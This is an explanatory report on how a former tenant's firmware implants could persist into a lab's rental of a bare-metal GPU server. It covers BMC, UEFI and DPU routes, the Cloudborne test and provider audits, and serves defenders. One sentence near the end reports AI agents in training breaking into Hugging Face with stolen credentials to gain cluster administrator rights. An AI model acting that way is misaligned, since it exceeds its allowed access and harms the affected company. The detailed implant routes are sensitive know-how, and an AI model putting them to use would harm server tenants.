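# Firmware Persistence Between Tenants of Rented Bare-Metal GPU Servers

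## What a bare-metal tenant controls and what the provider keeps

In bare-metal cloud rental, a customer (the tenant) has exclusive use of a whole physical server for the length of the rental. The provider, which owns or operates the server, then takes it back and rents it to someone else. Firmware, the software stored on a server's own components, stays in the machine between tenants. If one tenant alters it and the provider does not notice, the next tenant receives a server with the altered firmware. The security firm Eclypsium showed in 2019 that a harmless change it had made to the firmware of a rented IBM server survived the provider's clean-up.

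The division of control matters to AI companies because many of them rent bare-metal servers. In Computer Weekly's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure*, Oracle executive Nathan Thomas says the company's largest customers choose bare metal and run their own AI-driven software and platform management on it.

### The parts of an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a typical bare-metal GPU server. NVIDIA lists eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, two Intel Xeon processors, at least 2 TB of system memory, eight network cards for traffic within the cluster, eight data drives and two boot drives. The host consists of the Xeon processors, the system memory and the operating system that the tenant runs on them. The server also contains several other computers, although most tenants think of the host as the whole server.

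Each of these has firmware. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in non-volatile memory, so it remains when the power goes off. That memory is usually a flash chip, which often holds the component's settings as well. The UEFI firmware, which many people still call the BIOS, starts the main processors and loads the operating system. Besides code, its flash contains the cryptographic keys that help determine which updates the server will accept, according to Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*.

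The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board. Administrators use it to manage servers remotely, even when the operating system has crashed or has not been installed, so it must work independently of the host. In *Lights Out*, the security researcher HD Moore explains that an auxiliary power rail feeds the BMC's processor, memory and flash whenever the server has mains power, even if the host is off. The BMC boots before the host, keeps running after the host shuts down, and stops only when the server loses power. On the DGX B300, which has twelve power supplies, the host will not boot if fewer than three are working, leaving only the BMC available.

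According to Moore, one BMC login gives its holder control of the server's keyboard and screen, power switch, boot media and firmware updates. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes BMCs as trusted components that operate separately from the host's operating system and firmware. The NSA warns that an attacker could use BMC firmware to control a critical server while bypassing traditional security tools.

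Administrators can reach the BMC in two ways. Out-of-band access uses a network connection that does not depend on the host. The DGX B300 has a dedicated port for this, which a provider would normally attach to a separate management network. In-band access uses software on the host, which sends commands to the BMC over a connection inside the server called a host channel.

Two standard interfaces define the format of those commands. The older is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI). Its promoters, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NEC and Intel, jointly announced on Intel's site (2020) that they planned no further updates and advised buyers to consider a more modern interface, such as Redfish. DMTF's *Redfish Scalable Platforms Management API Specification* describes Redfish as a web-service-style interface for out-of-band management. Some new machines still support IPMI,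 including the DGX B300, which supports both interfaces.

The server also has two data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and operating systems. In the mode NVIDIA recommends, software on the host has no direct access to the DPU, so a provider can run its network and storage controls there, out of the tenant's reach. Each DPU also has its own UEFI firmware and BMC, which the provider has to maintain too.

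A root of trust is a component that is assumed to behave correctly and is the starting point for checking other components. A server may need more than one. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* gives the example of a disk controller with its own processor and firmware, which may need a chain of trust separate from the host's. Oracle uses the term more narrowly, for hardware whose only job is to trigger the wiping and reinstallation of server firmware and confirm that the process finished.

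### One rental from start to finish

Providers can use NVIDIA's open-source Infra Controller to run a site of bare-metal servers. Its manuals explain unusually explicitly what happens to a machine between customers. Other providers use their own systems, so the details below describe one of several designs.

When a new server arrives in the rack, the controller finds its BMC over the management network, inventories the hardware, and compares the UEFI and BMC firmware with the versions the site has approved. According to NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, the controller updates any host that doesn't meet this baseline and quarantines any host that it cannot bring up to it.

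To provision a server for its first tenant, the controller separates the server's networks from those of other customers, locks the UEFI settings, and turns off communication from the host to the BMC. It then installs the tenant's chosen operating system over the network and hands the machine over once the host starts booting.

The tenant runs the software after the handover, and the controller does not manage anything installed from that point. The provider still monitors temperatures, faults and other signs of health through the BMC and the DPU, but it postpones UEFI and BMC updates until the host is unoccupied.

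**Return and reclamation.** When the tenant deletes the rental through an interface, the provider begins reclamation, the process of taking the server back and preparing it for someone else. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* lists the steps in order. The host reboots into a small system supplied by the provider, and the DPU moves the host off the tenant's networks. Software on the host then erases the drives, checks a UEFI setting that requests a memory overwrite, and resets the InfiniBand network devices. The controller can also clear the TPM, a security chip that stores keys, on platforms that support the command. Attestation, a signed report of what firmware the machine is running, is off unless the provider has enabled it.

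Firmware gets lighter treatment than disks in this sequence. The operator verifies that host and DPU firmware match the site's default version. Reflashing, which overwrites the stored firmware with a known image, is one of a few manual procedures carried out only when site policy requires them. Oracle, according to Computer Weekly, wipes and reinstalls server firmware every time it provisions a machine for a tenant. Two reputable providers could therefore both say they sanitise servers between customers and mean different things by it.

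Once the checks pass, the server returns to the pool. When a customer requests a machine of that type through the controller's main interface, the software picks one at random from the customer's allocation. This step does not identify the server's previous tenant to the new one.

### Why erasing or replacing the disk is not enough

Reinstalling an operating system writes to the host's disk, but the UEFI firmware, the BMC firmware and the BMC's user accounts are stored on other chips. Moore points out that the host never writes to the BMC's flash during a reinstall. Replacing the disk brings new drive firmware but leaves the BMC's flash, the network cards, the GPUs and the server board unchanged.

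NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, which covers the model before the B300, lists firmware versions for about two dozen items, a few of them alternatives from rival suppliers. Besides the BMC and the UEFI firmware, they include power supplies, PCIe switches, programmable logic chips on two boards, Ethernet adapters, drives, the TPM, the GPUs, the switches that connect the GPUs, and the chips that act as roots of trust. Not every item offers an attacker a useful hiding place, and some may accept only images that the manufacturer has signed. But a procedure that only erases the drives does not examine any of this firmware.

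An implant here means any unauthorised code or setting placed to survive a replacement of the operating system. An extra administrator account on the BMC or a changed boot option would count. Settings deserve the same attention as code because signature checks on firmware updates neither prevent nor detect an account created with ordinary commands.

The cloud provider DigitalOcean says in *Can I make BIOS-level changes to bare metal GPUs?* that reprovisioning a server erases local data and reinstalls the operating system. The statement is a warning to tenants to back up their files, and the page does not describe what the company does between tenants. Still, a lab told "we reprovision every machine" should ask whether that includes firmware.

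### Who controls each layer

On a virtual machine, the provider runs a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one physical server among several customers and stands between each of them and the hardware. Bare metal removes that layer. The usual division of control looks like this:

| Layer | Bare-metal server | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Model, data and applications | Tenant | Tenant |
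| Operating system and drivers | Tenant | Tenant |
| Hypervisor | None, unless the tenant installs one | Provider |
| UEFI firmware and settings | Provider | Provider |
| BMC | Provider | Provider |
| DPU and the networks behind it | Provider | Provider |
| Firmware in GPUs, drives and network cards | Provider, though the tenant's software talks to the devices directly | Provider, usually behind the hypervisor |

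Providers handle the middle rows differently. DigitalOcean's tenants cannot reach the BIOS settings and must open a support ticket to have staff change them. NVIDIA's *Overview* of the Infra Controller says that tenants cannot reach the BMC from the host or over the network. They can still use the server's text console through a service that first checks that they are the machine's current owner.

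Where the table lists "Provider", the provider is supposed to control the component, but bare-metal hardware does not enforce this by itself. The tenant has full administrative rights on the host. Eclypsium notes that the host channels defined by IPMI have no authentication, so the BMC's signature check on firmware updates may be the only barrier to running arbitrary code in the BMC. Some BMCs lack that check, and others have flaws that let an attacker bypass it. The provider keeps control of the firmware only if it closes those channels or if the components reject unauthorized changes sent through them.

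A malicious customer of a virtual machine would first have to break out of the hypervisor, which Eclypsium considers harder than changing firmware directly on bare metal. But an attacker who did escape could use the firmware to reach other customers on the same server. Thomas says virtualisation imposes a "tax" on security as well as efficiency that Oracle's biggest customers would rather avoid. He is selling bare metal, but his point about security is sound for attacks between customers sharing a server. Exclusive use prevents those attacks, but it does not protect a customer from firmware changes made by a previous tenant.

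### What a lab has at stake

The most valuable thing on the server is likely to be the model. The eight GPUs of a DGX B300 have 2.3 TB of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 TB, so a single rented server can hold a complete copy of the weights. Training data and credentials also pass through the server. A thief could use the credentials, such as keys to the lab's storage or keys that admit the server to its cluster, long after the rental had ended.

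An implant in the BMC would be well placed to steal a tenant's data. Eclypsium says the controller has continual access to the host's files, memory, keyboard, screen and firmware, and can send data to an outside network. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports a test by the company's offensive security team. With control of a BMC, the team gained a command line on the host without any user's password and found the disk unencrypted. It also showed that it could change the host's UEFI settings and turn off Secure Boot, which lets only signed software start the machine. Disk encryption would have protected the files at rest, but it would do less for a model in use, because the host needs the decrypted weights in memory to run it.

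A component that can write to memory can also alter training data or model weights, and a lab might not notice a small change. Servers training one model together exchange results at every step, so a fault introduced on one can spread to the whole run. This risk follows from the component's access to memory, but none of the research cited here demonstrates such an attack on a training run. Disabling a server takes less skill, and Eclypsium has demonstrated that an attacker could do it permanently through the BMC.

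Such implants exist outside research laboratories. Moore cites iLOBleed, an implant that investigators found in the management controllers of HPE servers in 2021 and that could wipe the host's disks on command.

### Three adversaries

The provider has the most access. It holds the BMC passwords, runs the DPU and can replace firmware without touching the host. A dishonest provider, or one dishonest employee with the right permissions, could do anything described above, and a check that relies on the provider's tools would not reveal it. Labs have to manage this risk mainly through their choice of provider, contracts, and evidence from the hardware maker rather than the provider.

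An outsider on the management network starts with less access and needs a BMC password or a flaw that makes one unnecessary, neither of which is rare. NVIDIA's team found 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits, including one that worked before login. Moore scanned the public internet in 2026 and counted 83,659 BMCs that answered, although BMCs should never be exposed there. The scan does not show how many belong to companies that rent out GPUs. The provider's main defence against this attacker is to isolate the management network, which a tenant can ask about but can hardly inspect.

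The main subject here is the former tenant, who did not need to break in because the provider rented them full control of the host. The former tenant may not be an attacker. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) warns that a malware infection on the previous tenant's own systems could also have changed the firmware. The provider normally shares the lab's interest in returning the machine to a known state, and NVIDIA lists "The machine is untrustworthy" first among the Infra Controller's operating principles.

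Unlike the other attackers, a former tenant has difficulty targeting a particular lab, because they cannot choose who rents the server next and assignment is random. Their odds are poor if the provider has thousands of identical servers and many customers, but good if it has only a few dozen servers and rents most of them to the same AI company. An attacker with enough money can also improve the odds by renting several machines in turn and leaving malicious firmware on each.

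## What tests on rented servers have found

Cloudborne, an experiment Eclypsium ran on IBM's SoftLayer cloud in 2018, is still the best-documented test of whether a firmware change can pass from one tenant to the next. Later tests have covered many more providers, including those that rent GPUs to AI companies, but they mostly show what a tenant can access during a rental. They give much less evidence of what stays in the machine afterwards.

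### The Cloudborne experiment

IBM bought SoftLayer, a hosting company, in 2013 and later merged it into IBM Cloud. SoftLayer offered bare-metal servers in most of its 35 data centres. Eclypsium picked SoftLayer because the hardware was easy to rent, then noticed that some of the servers came from Supermicro, whose BMCs it already knew to be vulnerable. SoftLayer also bought from other manufacturers, and many other providers used Supermicro servers.

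The researchers had to rent the same physical machine twice, so they looked for a data centre with a small stock of one type of server. The first rental took about 45 minutes to set up. They confirmed that the server's BMC was running the newest firmware listed on Supermicro's site, and they recorded the chassis and product serial numbers so they could recognise the machine if they got it back.

They then flipped a single bit in the BMC's firmware image, inside a text file comment where it could not affect how the controller worked, and installed the altered image. They also added a BMC management account with administrator rights. Eclypsium says that any customer could have made the firmware change without hacking skills. The failure was in the BMC itself, which accepted an image that its manufacturer had not produced.

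After the researchers released the server, IBM put it through reclamation. The researchers repeatedly requested servers from a different account until IBM assigned them one with the same chassis serial number.

IBM's process had deleted the extra account but left the altered firmware in place, which showed that IBM had not reflashed the BMC. The BMC also still had its old logs and the same root password. A new tenant could have read the logs to learn what the previous one had been doing, and a former tenant who had learned the password could more easily have taken control of the machine again.

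IBM's clean-up process covered user accounts, so anyone who checked only the list of users would have concluded that the server was clean. Comparing version numbers would probably have missed the firmware change too, because flipping a bit in a comment doesn't change the version number. NVIDIA's Infra Controller relies on comparing version numbers by default, but it also turns off the host's connection to the BMC, a connection that SoftLayer's tenants could use.

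### IBM's response and the argument over severity

Eclypsium sent IBM its first advisory on 6 September 2018, and IBM acknowledged it four days later. Eclypsium followed up three times before IBM's vulnerability team replied on 18 October, asking it to resubmit the report through IBM's web forms, which it did by the next day. On 16 November, Eclypsium told IBM that it planned to publish in the first week of December, but received no answer. It postponed publication, notified the coordinating bodies CERT and ICASI in January 2019, and gave IBM a final draft on 20 February.

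IBM published its statement on 25 February, 172 days after the first advisory, and Eclypsium published its research the next day. Eclypsium said that as of 16 February it had seen no sign of the remedies IBM later announced.

IBM (2019) confirmed the central finding that a tenant could overwrite the BMC's firmware and return the server to the pool, and that the altered firmware could then attack the next user. IBM said it would start reflashing every BMC with factory firmware before giving the server to another customer, even if the BMC already reported the current version. It would also erase the BMC's logs and generate new passwords. These measures correspond to the three things Eclypsium had found left behind.

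IBM promised to reflash the BMC at every change of customer, even if it was "already reporting up-to-date firmware". SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* described the remedy as a firmware update, which is a weaker measure because a provider installs it once and the next tenant could overwrite it. IBM's statement covers only the BMC, not the UEFI firmware, the drives or the network cards. Eclypsium said it was relieved by the announcement but did not report repeating the experiment to confirm the fix.

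According to SC Media, IBM's security team rated the flaw "low" severity. Eclypsium rated it "critical", with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where "low" scores go up to 3.9. CVSS is a standard formula that combines how easy an attack is with how much damage it can do.

Eclypsium scored the attack as needing no existing privileges, although the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. This is debatable but defensible, because the provider gives those rights to anyone who pays for a server. Counting them as a requirement lowers the score to 8.2, which is still "high". Also rating the attack as difficult and the damage as limited in every respect lowers it to 5.0, which is "medium". A "low" score is hard to reach from the published facts, though IBM may have used a different scale.

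One of IBM's two reasons for thinking the danger limited was that a BMC has too little processing power and memory to make such attacks easy. Eclypsium answered that the BMC's access to the host makes it dangerous even if its own hardware is modest. IBM's argument has some merit for bulk theft. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for a management port, copying a 1 TB model would take more than two hours even if the BMC could use the connection's full speed. The argument has almost no merit for the theft of credentials, which may be only a few hundred bytes long.

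IBM also said that each client's BMCs sat on a private network, separate from those of other clients and from servers awaiting a customer. That would make it harder for a former tenant to send commands to an implant after the server changed hands. Eclypsium's argument is still stronger, because this separation would not stop an implant that acted without instructions. Eclypsium also noted that a BMC might be able to reconfigure the host's own network connection and send data out that way.

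### What one harmless change can prove

Eclypsium's test showed that IBM's reclamation process could pass altered BMC firmware to another account. It also showed that a provider can do a real clean-up, with visible results, and still miss the flash. If IBM treated every server of that model the same way, others would have come back in the same condition, but Eclypsium tested only one.

Eclypsium's published account contains a test of only one provider, so it cannot show how common the problem was. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, described the weakness as common to many providers. Its vice-president of engineering, John Loucaides, told the trade publication Data Center Knowledge that almost everybody was ignoring the firmware layer, according to an article on ITPro Today. He was probably right about the industry in 2019. The research community had been discussing the problem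 for some time, and Eclypsium cites a presentation from the 2018 ShmooCon security conference on how bare-metal providers should recover firmware.

Eclypsium's researchers altered only the BMC, though they warned that a tenant could also place an implant in the UEFI firmware, a drive or a network adapter. A provider that responded to Cloudborne by reflashing its BMCs would have fixed the problem they demonstrated but might not have reflashed the other components.

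Eclypsium's experiment was harder than an attack would be, because Eclypsium had to rent the same server again to inspect it. An attacker who did not care which customer received the implant could release the server and wait. Eclypsium points out that a bare-metal server may pass through dozens of customers, each with direct control of the hardware. An implant left by one customer could affect every later one until someone rewrites the component that holds it.

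A flipped bit in a comment is also much simpler than a working implant, which would have to run reliably and reach something valuable without drawing attention. Other research has demonstrated much of what such an implant would need to do. For instance, NVIDIA's offensive security team has shown that control of a BMC can lead to control of the host.

In October 2026 Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated an attack on an AI model itself. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes how an infrastructure compromise could change a model's reasoning without being detected by traditional security controls. A Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), says the researchers altered a model's weights remotely. In one case they made the model give a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and in another case an altered model advised a patient with chest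 pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that strong protections on memory access can block this kind of attack.

Neither account of the demonstration mentions a rented server or a change of tenant. The demonstration makes the possible harm more concrete by showing that a model's weights can be altered, but it adds no evidence that an implant would survive reclamation. Cloudborne provides that evidence for one type of server in 2018. A test that combined the two, by keeping a working implant in place through reclamation and then using it to reach a second account's model, would establish much more than either does alone.

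### Demirkapi's study of GPU clouds

Cloudborne concerned ordinary servers at a large, established company. In *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON 33 in August 2025, the security researcher Bill Demirkapi (2025) discussed bare-metal providers that serve machine-learning customers. He argued that old weaknesses in firmware, hardware and networks could let one tenant compromise others, and that the trend toward bare metal had brought decades-old attacks back into use. In his abstract, he said he would present real-world examples of hijacked provisioning, persistent firmware implants, intercepted network traffic and compromised machine-learning work.

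Most of these problems were publicly documented before the 2020s, so a provider that entered the market in that decade could have learned about them before buying its first server. Demirkapi's reading list begins with slides from ShmooCon 2018 and includes a 2013 guide to testing IPMI.

The abstract does not name the providers or give the number of machines, so it cannot be used to estimate how many GPU clouds have these problems. According to the abstract, the talk covers how major cloud providers mitigate the threats, but the abstract does not include how the affected companies responded.

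A machine-written summary of Demirkapi's talk is more detailed but less reliable. It lists persistent changes to the UEFI firmware's boot process, control of BMCs, and backdoors in option ROMs, which are small pieces of add-in card firmware that run as the server starts. It also mentions a way to run code on another tenant's machine through unencrypted network provisioning. The summary contrasts the GPU specialists with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which it describes as having invested more in security.

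If the summary is accurate, the option-ROM result extends Cloudborne to another component. However, the backdoors reportedly survived an operating system reinstall, which is an easier test than surviving reclamation because a tenant can reinstall the operating system without giving the server back. To show that a change reaches the next customer, testers would also need to follow the other half of Eclypsium's method by releasing the server, letting the provider process it, and identifying it again from a new account. The summary mentions no such test.

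The attack on provisioning crosses the boundary between tenants without leaving anything in firmware. Someone who can tamper with the operating system while the provider installs it over the network can compromise a server even if its firmware is clean. A lab that asked its provider only about reflashing would miss this risk.

### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 providers

The research firm SemiAnalysis has published the broadest set of results. Between April and July 2026, it tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for ClusterMAX, its rating system for GPU clouds. Most of the providers were "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report that the team looked for outdated software and configuration mistakes that were already publicly known, rather than inventing new attacks. Vendors or researchers had described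 some of these problems more than three years earlier.

The team still crossed the boundary between tenants repeatedly:

| Weakness | What the testers reached |
|---|---|
| BMC networks open to tenants | Information about other tenants |
| Wrong or missing security keys on InfiniBand, the fast network between GPU servers | At one provider, the names of 532 machines and endpoints, some belonging to other customers; at another, 80 machines from a rental of four |
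| One monitoring key with access to everything | Logs and usage figures for all of one provider's tenants, including banks and a national intelligence agency |
| Outdated software for running containers | Administrator rights on the virtual machine beneath the container, at several providers |
| Cluster-control software shared between tenants, with components more than two years out of date | The ability to run code in a second tenant's environment, which the testers also owned |
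| A DPU that trusted the host | A direct path from the host to the DPU, on at least one server |

Several of these weaknesses affect bare-metal tenants less than other customers. An AI lab that rents whole servers and runs its own cluster software does not depend on containers to keep other customers out, and Nanos and colleagues say this is one reason frontier labs rent bare metal. Such labs also tend to limit the provider's staff to read-only access. The labs remain exposed to mistakes with BMC networks, InfiniBand keys and DPUs, because the provider controls them.

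A tenant who can reach other customers' BMCs over an open BMC network might be able to attack a server while a lab is using it, rather than leaving an implant in a server and hoping that the lab rents it next. SemiAnalysis reports seeing information about other tenants through such networks, but does not report logging in to another tenant's BMC or changing its firmware.

The DPU result is the most relevant to persistence. By default, the DPU trusts the host's administrator, who on a rented bare-metal server is the tenant it is supposed to restrict. In this mode, the host can even install a new operating system on the DPU. Another mode blocks the host's access to the DPU, but it must be enabled. The testers found the DPU accessible from the host on at least one server, but they checked only a handful of providers, so the share of servers affected could be small or large.

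Nanos and colleagues warn that changes to a DPU survive reinstallation of the host, for the same reason that changes to a BMC do, but they do not describe altering a DPU, returning the server and finding the change on the next rental. They also criticise providers that pass used machines from one tenant to the next without automated provisioning of hardware, firmware and operating systems. Such a provider would be unlikely to remove an implant. The article does not name these providers or say how many there are.

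Providers knew that SemiAnalysis would rate their clusters, which should have encouraged care, but in at least one case it had the opposite effect. That provider said an InfiniBand key was missing because it had rushed to hand over the machines before finishing its normal commissioning. The article describes individual cases and does not give the number of providers, out of 25, that had each fault. SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found, and before publishing it either received written confirmation of a fix or checked the fix itself. The results therefore describe the clusters during testing, and some of those providers will be safer now.

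Together, the tests make it likely that some GPU clouds would still fail a repeat of Cloudborne, but they do not show that any particular one would.

### Why no confirmed attack is public

No confirmed case of a malicious firmware implant passing from one cloud tenant to another appears to be public as of December 2026. IBM said in 2019 that it had found no indication of malicious use of the Cloudborne weakness, but it did not explain how it had checked. The known examples are demonstrations by researchers on machines they had rented.

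Attackers are interested in BMCs. In 2021, the iLOBleed implant showed that malicious code could reside in a management controller. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a BMC vulnerability with the maximum CVSS score of 10, which later became the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Neither case is evidence that malicious code has passed from one cloud customer to another.

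A transfer between tenants becomes public only if someone examines the right component, recognises the change, traces it to a former tenant and discloses it. Security software on the host watches the operating system and cannot normally read the BMC's flash. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) noted that tenants had no programmatic way to verify the firmware on the servers they rented. Even a tenant who found an implant would not know who had used the machine before, since only the provider has the rental records.

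If a provider reflashes every returned server without first saving or measuring the old firmware image, it removes any implant along with the evidence of it. IBM's announced remedy would protect the next customer, but as described it would not let IBM determine whether the previous customer had left anything behind.

Providers vary in how willing they are to disclose problems. After SemiAnalysis reported that other customers' machines were visible on one provider's network, the provider's marketing team asked twice for the sentence to be removed or softened because it could damage the brand. A firmware implant left by a former customer would be considerably more embarrassing to a provider than that earlier finding.

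The absence of public reports is weak evidence that transfers are rare if few transfers would be detected. Suppose each transfer has an independent probability *d* of becoming public. The probability of hearing nothing after *n* transfers is then (1 − *d*)^*n*. If *d* is 50%, five transfers would all go unreported only about 3% of the time, so an absence of reports would be good evidence that there had been few. If *d* is 1%, fifty transfers would all go unreported about 60% of the time. Nobody knows *d*, but for most of the period since Cloudborne it has probably been closer to 1% than to 50%.

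A serious objection to that estimate comes from *Automated Bare-Metal Remediation*, a 2026 talk at the Open Source Firmware Conference. It calls detection of firmware compromise "a solved problem" for operators of very large fleets and argues that recovery is the unsolved part. If that is right, the absence of reports from the largest clouds carries more weight. But the talk's detection method measures the firmware and software that the host runs as it starts, so it could miss a change confined to the BMC. The claim also concerns only the largest operators, whereas SemiAnalysis found providers that had not installed years-old security updates. A company that detects an implant may also choose not to disclose it.

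The lack of public reports may also mean that such attacks are rare because attackers have easier options. In July 2026, according to Nanos and colleagues, AI agents that OpenAI was training used software flaws and stolen credentials to break into the AI company Hugging Face and gain administrator rights on several of its clusters. They did not need a firmware implant. An ordinary criminal looking for any valuable data would probably choose a similar route. A firmware implant makes more sense for a patient, well-funded attacker who wants lasting access to a few targets, and such an attacker is also the least likely to appear in public records.

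## Listing where a former tenant's code could remain

An implant can survive a change of tenants only in a component that keeps its contents between rentals, and it harms the next tenant only if that component can reach something valuable. A lab can list the server's components and ask who can write to each one, whether it accepts only signed updates, what it keeps without power, and what it could reach during the next rental.

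Published findings about these components fall into four categories. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. Code execution means the attacker's software runs on the component. Persistence means the software, or a changed setting, remains after a restart or the installation of a new operating system. Cross-tenant persistence means it also remains after reclamation and so reaches the next customer. Most research has shown only code execution or persistence, but Cloudborne demonstrated cross-tenant persistence.

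### The inventory

| Component | Who can write to it | Signed updates | Kept without power | Possible reach in the next tenancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | A BMC administrator; the host's administrator if the host channel is open | Varies by model, and some checks fail | Yes | Console, boot media, UEFI settings and, on some models, host memory |
| BMC accounts and settings | The same people | No; ordinary commands change them | Yes | Remote control of the server for anyone who can reach the BMC |
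| UEFI code | The BMC; host software that defeats the flash's write protection | Usually, but a direct write to the chip avoids the check | Yes | Everything the host runs |
| UEFI variables | The host's administrator; the BMC | Only some, such as Secure Boot keys | Yes | Boot order and Secure Boot |
| Expansion-card boot code | Depends on the card | Depends on the card | Yes | The host, before the operating system starts |
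| Network cards | Not established | Not established | Yes | Network traffic, and any host memory the card may use |
| DPUs | The provider; in the default mode, also the host's administrator | Not established | Yes | The tenant's network and storage |
| GPUs | Not established | Not established | Firmware yes, working memory no | Model weights and data |
| NVSwitch chips, which connect the GPUs | Not established | Not established | Yes | Data passing between GPUs |
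| NVMe drives | Host software, if the drive allows it | Not established | Yes | Stored files and boot software |
| Board controllers, such as programmable logic chips and power supplies | Not established | Not established | Yes | Power and reset; possibly the BMC |

Entries marked "Not established" are questions for the manufacturer, which may have documented the answer. The last column is mostly inference from what each component does, though researchers have demonstrated parts of it for the BMC and the UEFI firmware.

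Turning off the host does not clear the BMC's working memory, because the auxiliary power rail keeps the BMC running. Code that exists only in that memory can persist through a host restart and a new operating system, until someone restarts the BMC or cuts the mains power. A provider that does neither between tenants could pass the code on, and comparing the flash with a known image would not detect it.

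### UEFI code and variables

The UEFI flash contains code and variables. Variables are settings, such as the boot order, that the firmware and the operating system change in normal use. A fixed signature over the whole chip would fail after the first such change, so checks on the code usually exclude the variables.

A former tenant's code could remain in the server's UEFI flash. The server normally blocks the operating system from writing to this flash directly, but flaws in the firmware can remove that protection. In *Breaking Firmware Trust From Pre-EFI*, Matrosov (2022) assumes an attacker who already has administrator rights on the host, as a bare-metal tenant does. The attacker uses a firmware flaw to run code in System Management Mode, a processor mode with more privilege than the operating system. Matrosov says the attacker could then place an implant among the UEFI variables or elsewhere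 in the flash, where it would remain after the operating system was replaced.

heise online's *AMI Aptio BIOS* reports that a flaw in Aptio, the UEFI firmware that AMI sells to computer makers, lets an attacker move from the operating system into System Management Mode and bypass the flash's write protection. Changed firmware then survives reinstalling the operating system. The security firm Binarly found this old flaw still present in working systems in 2025.

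Criminals and spies have used such implants outside the laboratory. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on detecting UEFI attacks, describes MoonBounce, which was stored in the UEFI flash and interfered with the boot process. MoonBounce is evidence of persistence, but *Peacock* does not connect it with rented servers. *Peacock* also notes that signed updates do not help if an attacker has compromised the manufacturer's update system.

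A former tenant can sometimes tamper with the boot process by changing a firmware variable, without changing any code. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosures, describes servers whose flash includes the UEFI Shell, a command-line tool that runs before the operating system. Someone who can modify the boot configuration may be able to add entries that start the shell, even when Secure Boot is on and the firmware is supposed to block it. The firmware code would still match the manufacturer's image, so a check limited to code would miss the change.

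### Cards, GPUs, drives and small controllers

A network card can affect the host through its boot code (option ROM) and through separate firmware that runs on the card and handles traffic while the server is on. Secure Boot can reject unsigned boot code when the host loads it, but it does not examine the firmware running on the card. A provider's statement that Secure Boot covers its expansion cards therefore applies only to their boot code.

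A lab's own list needs separate entries for a DPU's operating system, UEFI firmware and BMC. The DPU's default mode allows a tenant to replace its operating system. A former tenant who did so could observe the next tenant's network and storage traffic, unless the provider reinstalled the DPU or the new tenant encrypted the traffic before it left the host.

The gaps in this inventory matter most for GPUs, because they handle the most valuable data. NVIDIA publishes firmware versions for the GPUs and NVSwitch chips in its DGX B200, so there must be some way to update them. A lab cannot learn from a version number whether a tenant can start an update from the host, whether the chip rejects an unsigned image, or whether it accepts an older signed version with known flaws. A lab should ask these questions separately about the GPUs and the board that carries the switches. Neither Eclypsium nor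 SemiAnalysis reported altering a GPU's firmware in their tests on rented servers, so their results don't show how hard it would be.

The NVMe standard defines commands that let host software load new firmware into a drive, although the manufacturer decides which images the drive accepts. A drive with altered firmware could return different boot files from the ones the provider wrote, and disk encryption would not help if the boot partition were unencrypted.

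Smaller components matter because many communicate with the BMC. GPUs, network cards, power supplies and the drive backplane share a management bus, which the BMC uses to request a description from each part. According to Moore, the bus does not authenticate senders, and some BMC software mishandles malformed replies. An attacker could start from a counterfeit part, a second-hand riser card or a network card with faulty firmware, for example. A former tenant who altered a card's firmware would have the same starting point. After the provider reflashed the BMC, the card could in principle attack it again, so cleaning the BMC alone might not be enough. This possibility is inferred from the design of the bus, whereas there is direct evidence for attacks that start on the host.

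### From the host into the BMC

A tenant starts with full control of the host, so what the tenant can leave on the BMC depends largely on the host's connections to it. Moore describes three such connections, none of which requires a BMC password.

The most common route from the host to the baseboard management controller (BMC) is the channel that carries IPMI commands. Commands sent this way aren't tied to a login session, so OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware that many manufacturers build on, gives them administrator rights. Software with full rights on the host can therefore create BMC accounts and change passwords. OpenBMC includes a filter that accepts only approved commands from the host, but the operator has to turn it on. Lenovo's BMCs let the operator choose the privilege level for commands from the host.

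HPE servers also have their own channel, which gives host software full administrative access to Redfish without a login. HPE ships this as a feature. A provider that turns off only the standard IPMI channel on an HPE server leaves this one open.

The third connection is built into the BMC chip. ASPEED, which makes BMC chips for many server brands, gave its AST2400 and AST2500 models four bridges between the host and the BMC's memory. They let the host read and write any address the BMC uses, including its flash controller and the memory its operating system runs in. The bridges are enabled by default, but BMC firmware can disable each one. The resulting vulnerability, CVE-2019-6260, became public in January 2019, and affected products kept shipping for years.

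These bridges are more serious than an open command channel because using them involves no BMC login and sends nothing over the management network, so the provider's usual logs may contain no record of it. A write through the flash controller also bypasses the BMC's update process, which would normally check the signature.

CVE-2019-6260 can let an attacker run code on the BMC. The attacker gains persistence by using the vulnerability to change the flash, and that change reaches the next tenant only if the provider does not remove it. A lab can ask which ASPEED chip the server uses and whether its firmware closes all four bridges. An answer that covers only IPMI is not enough, because the bridges do not depend on IPMI.

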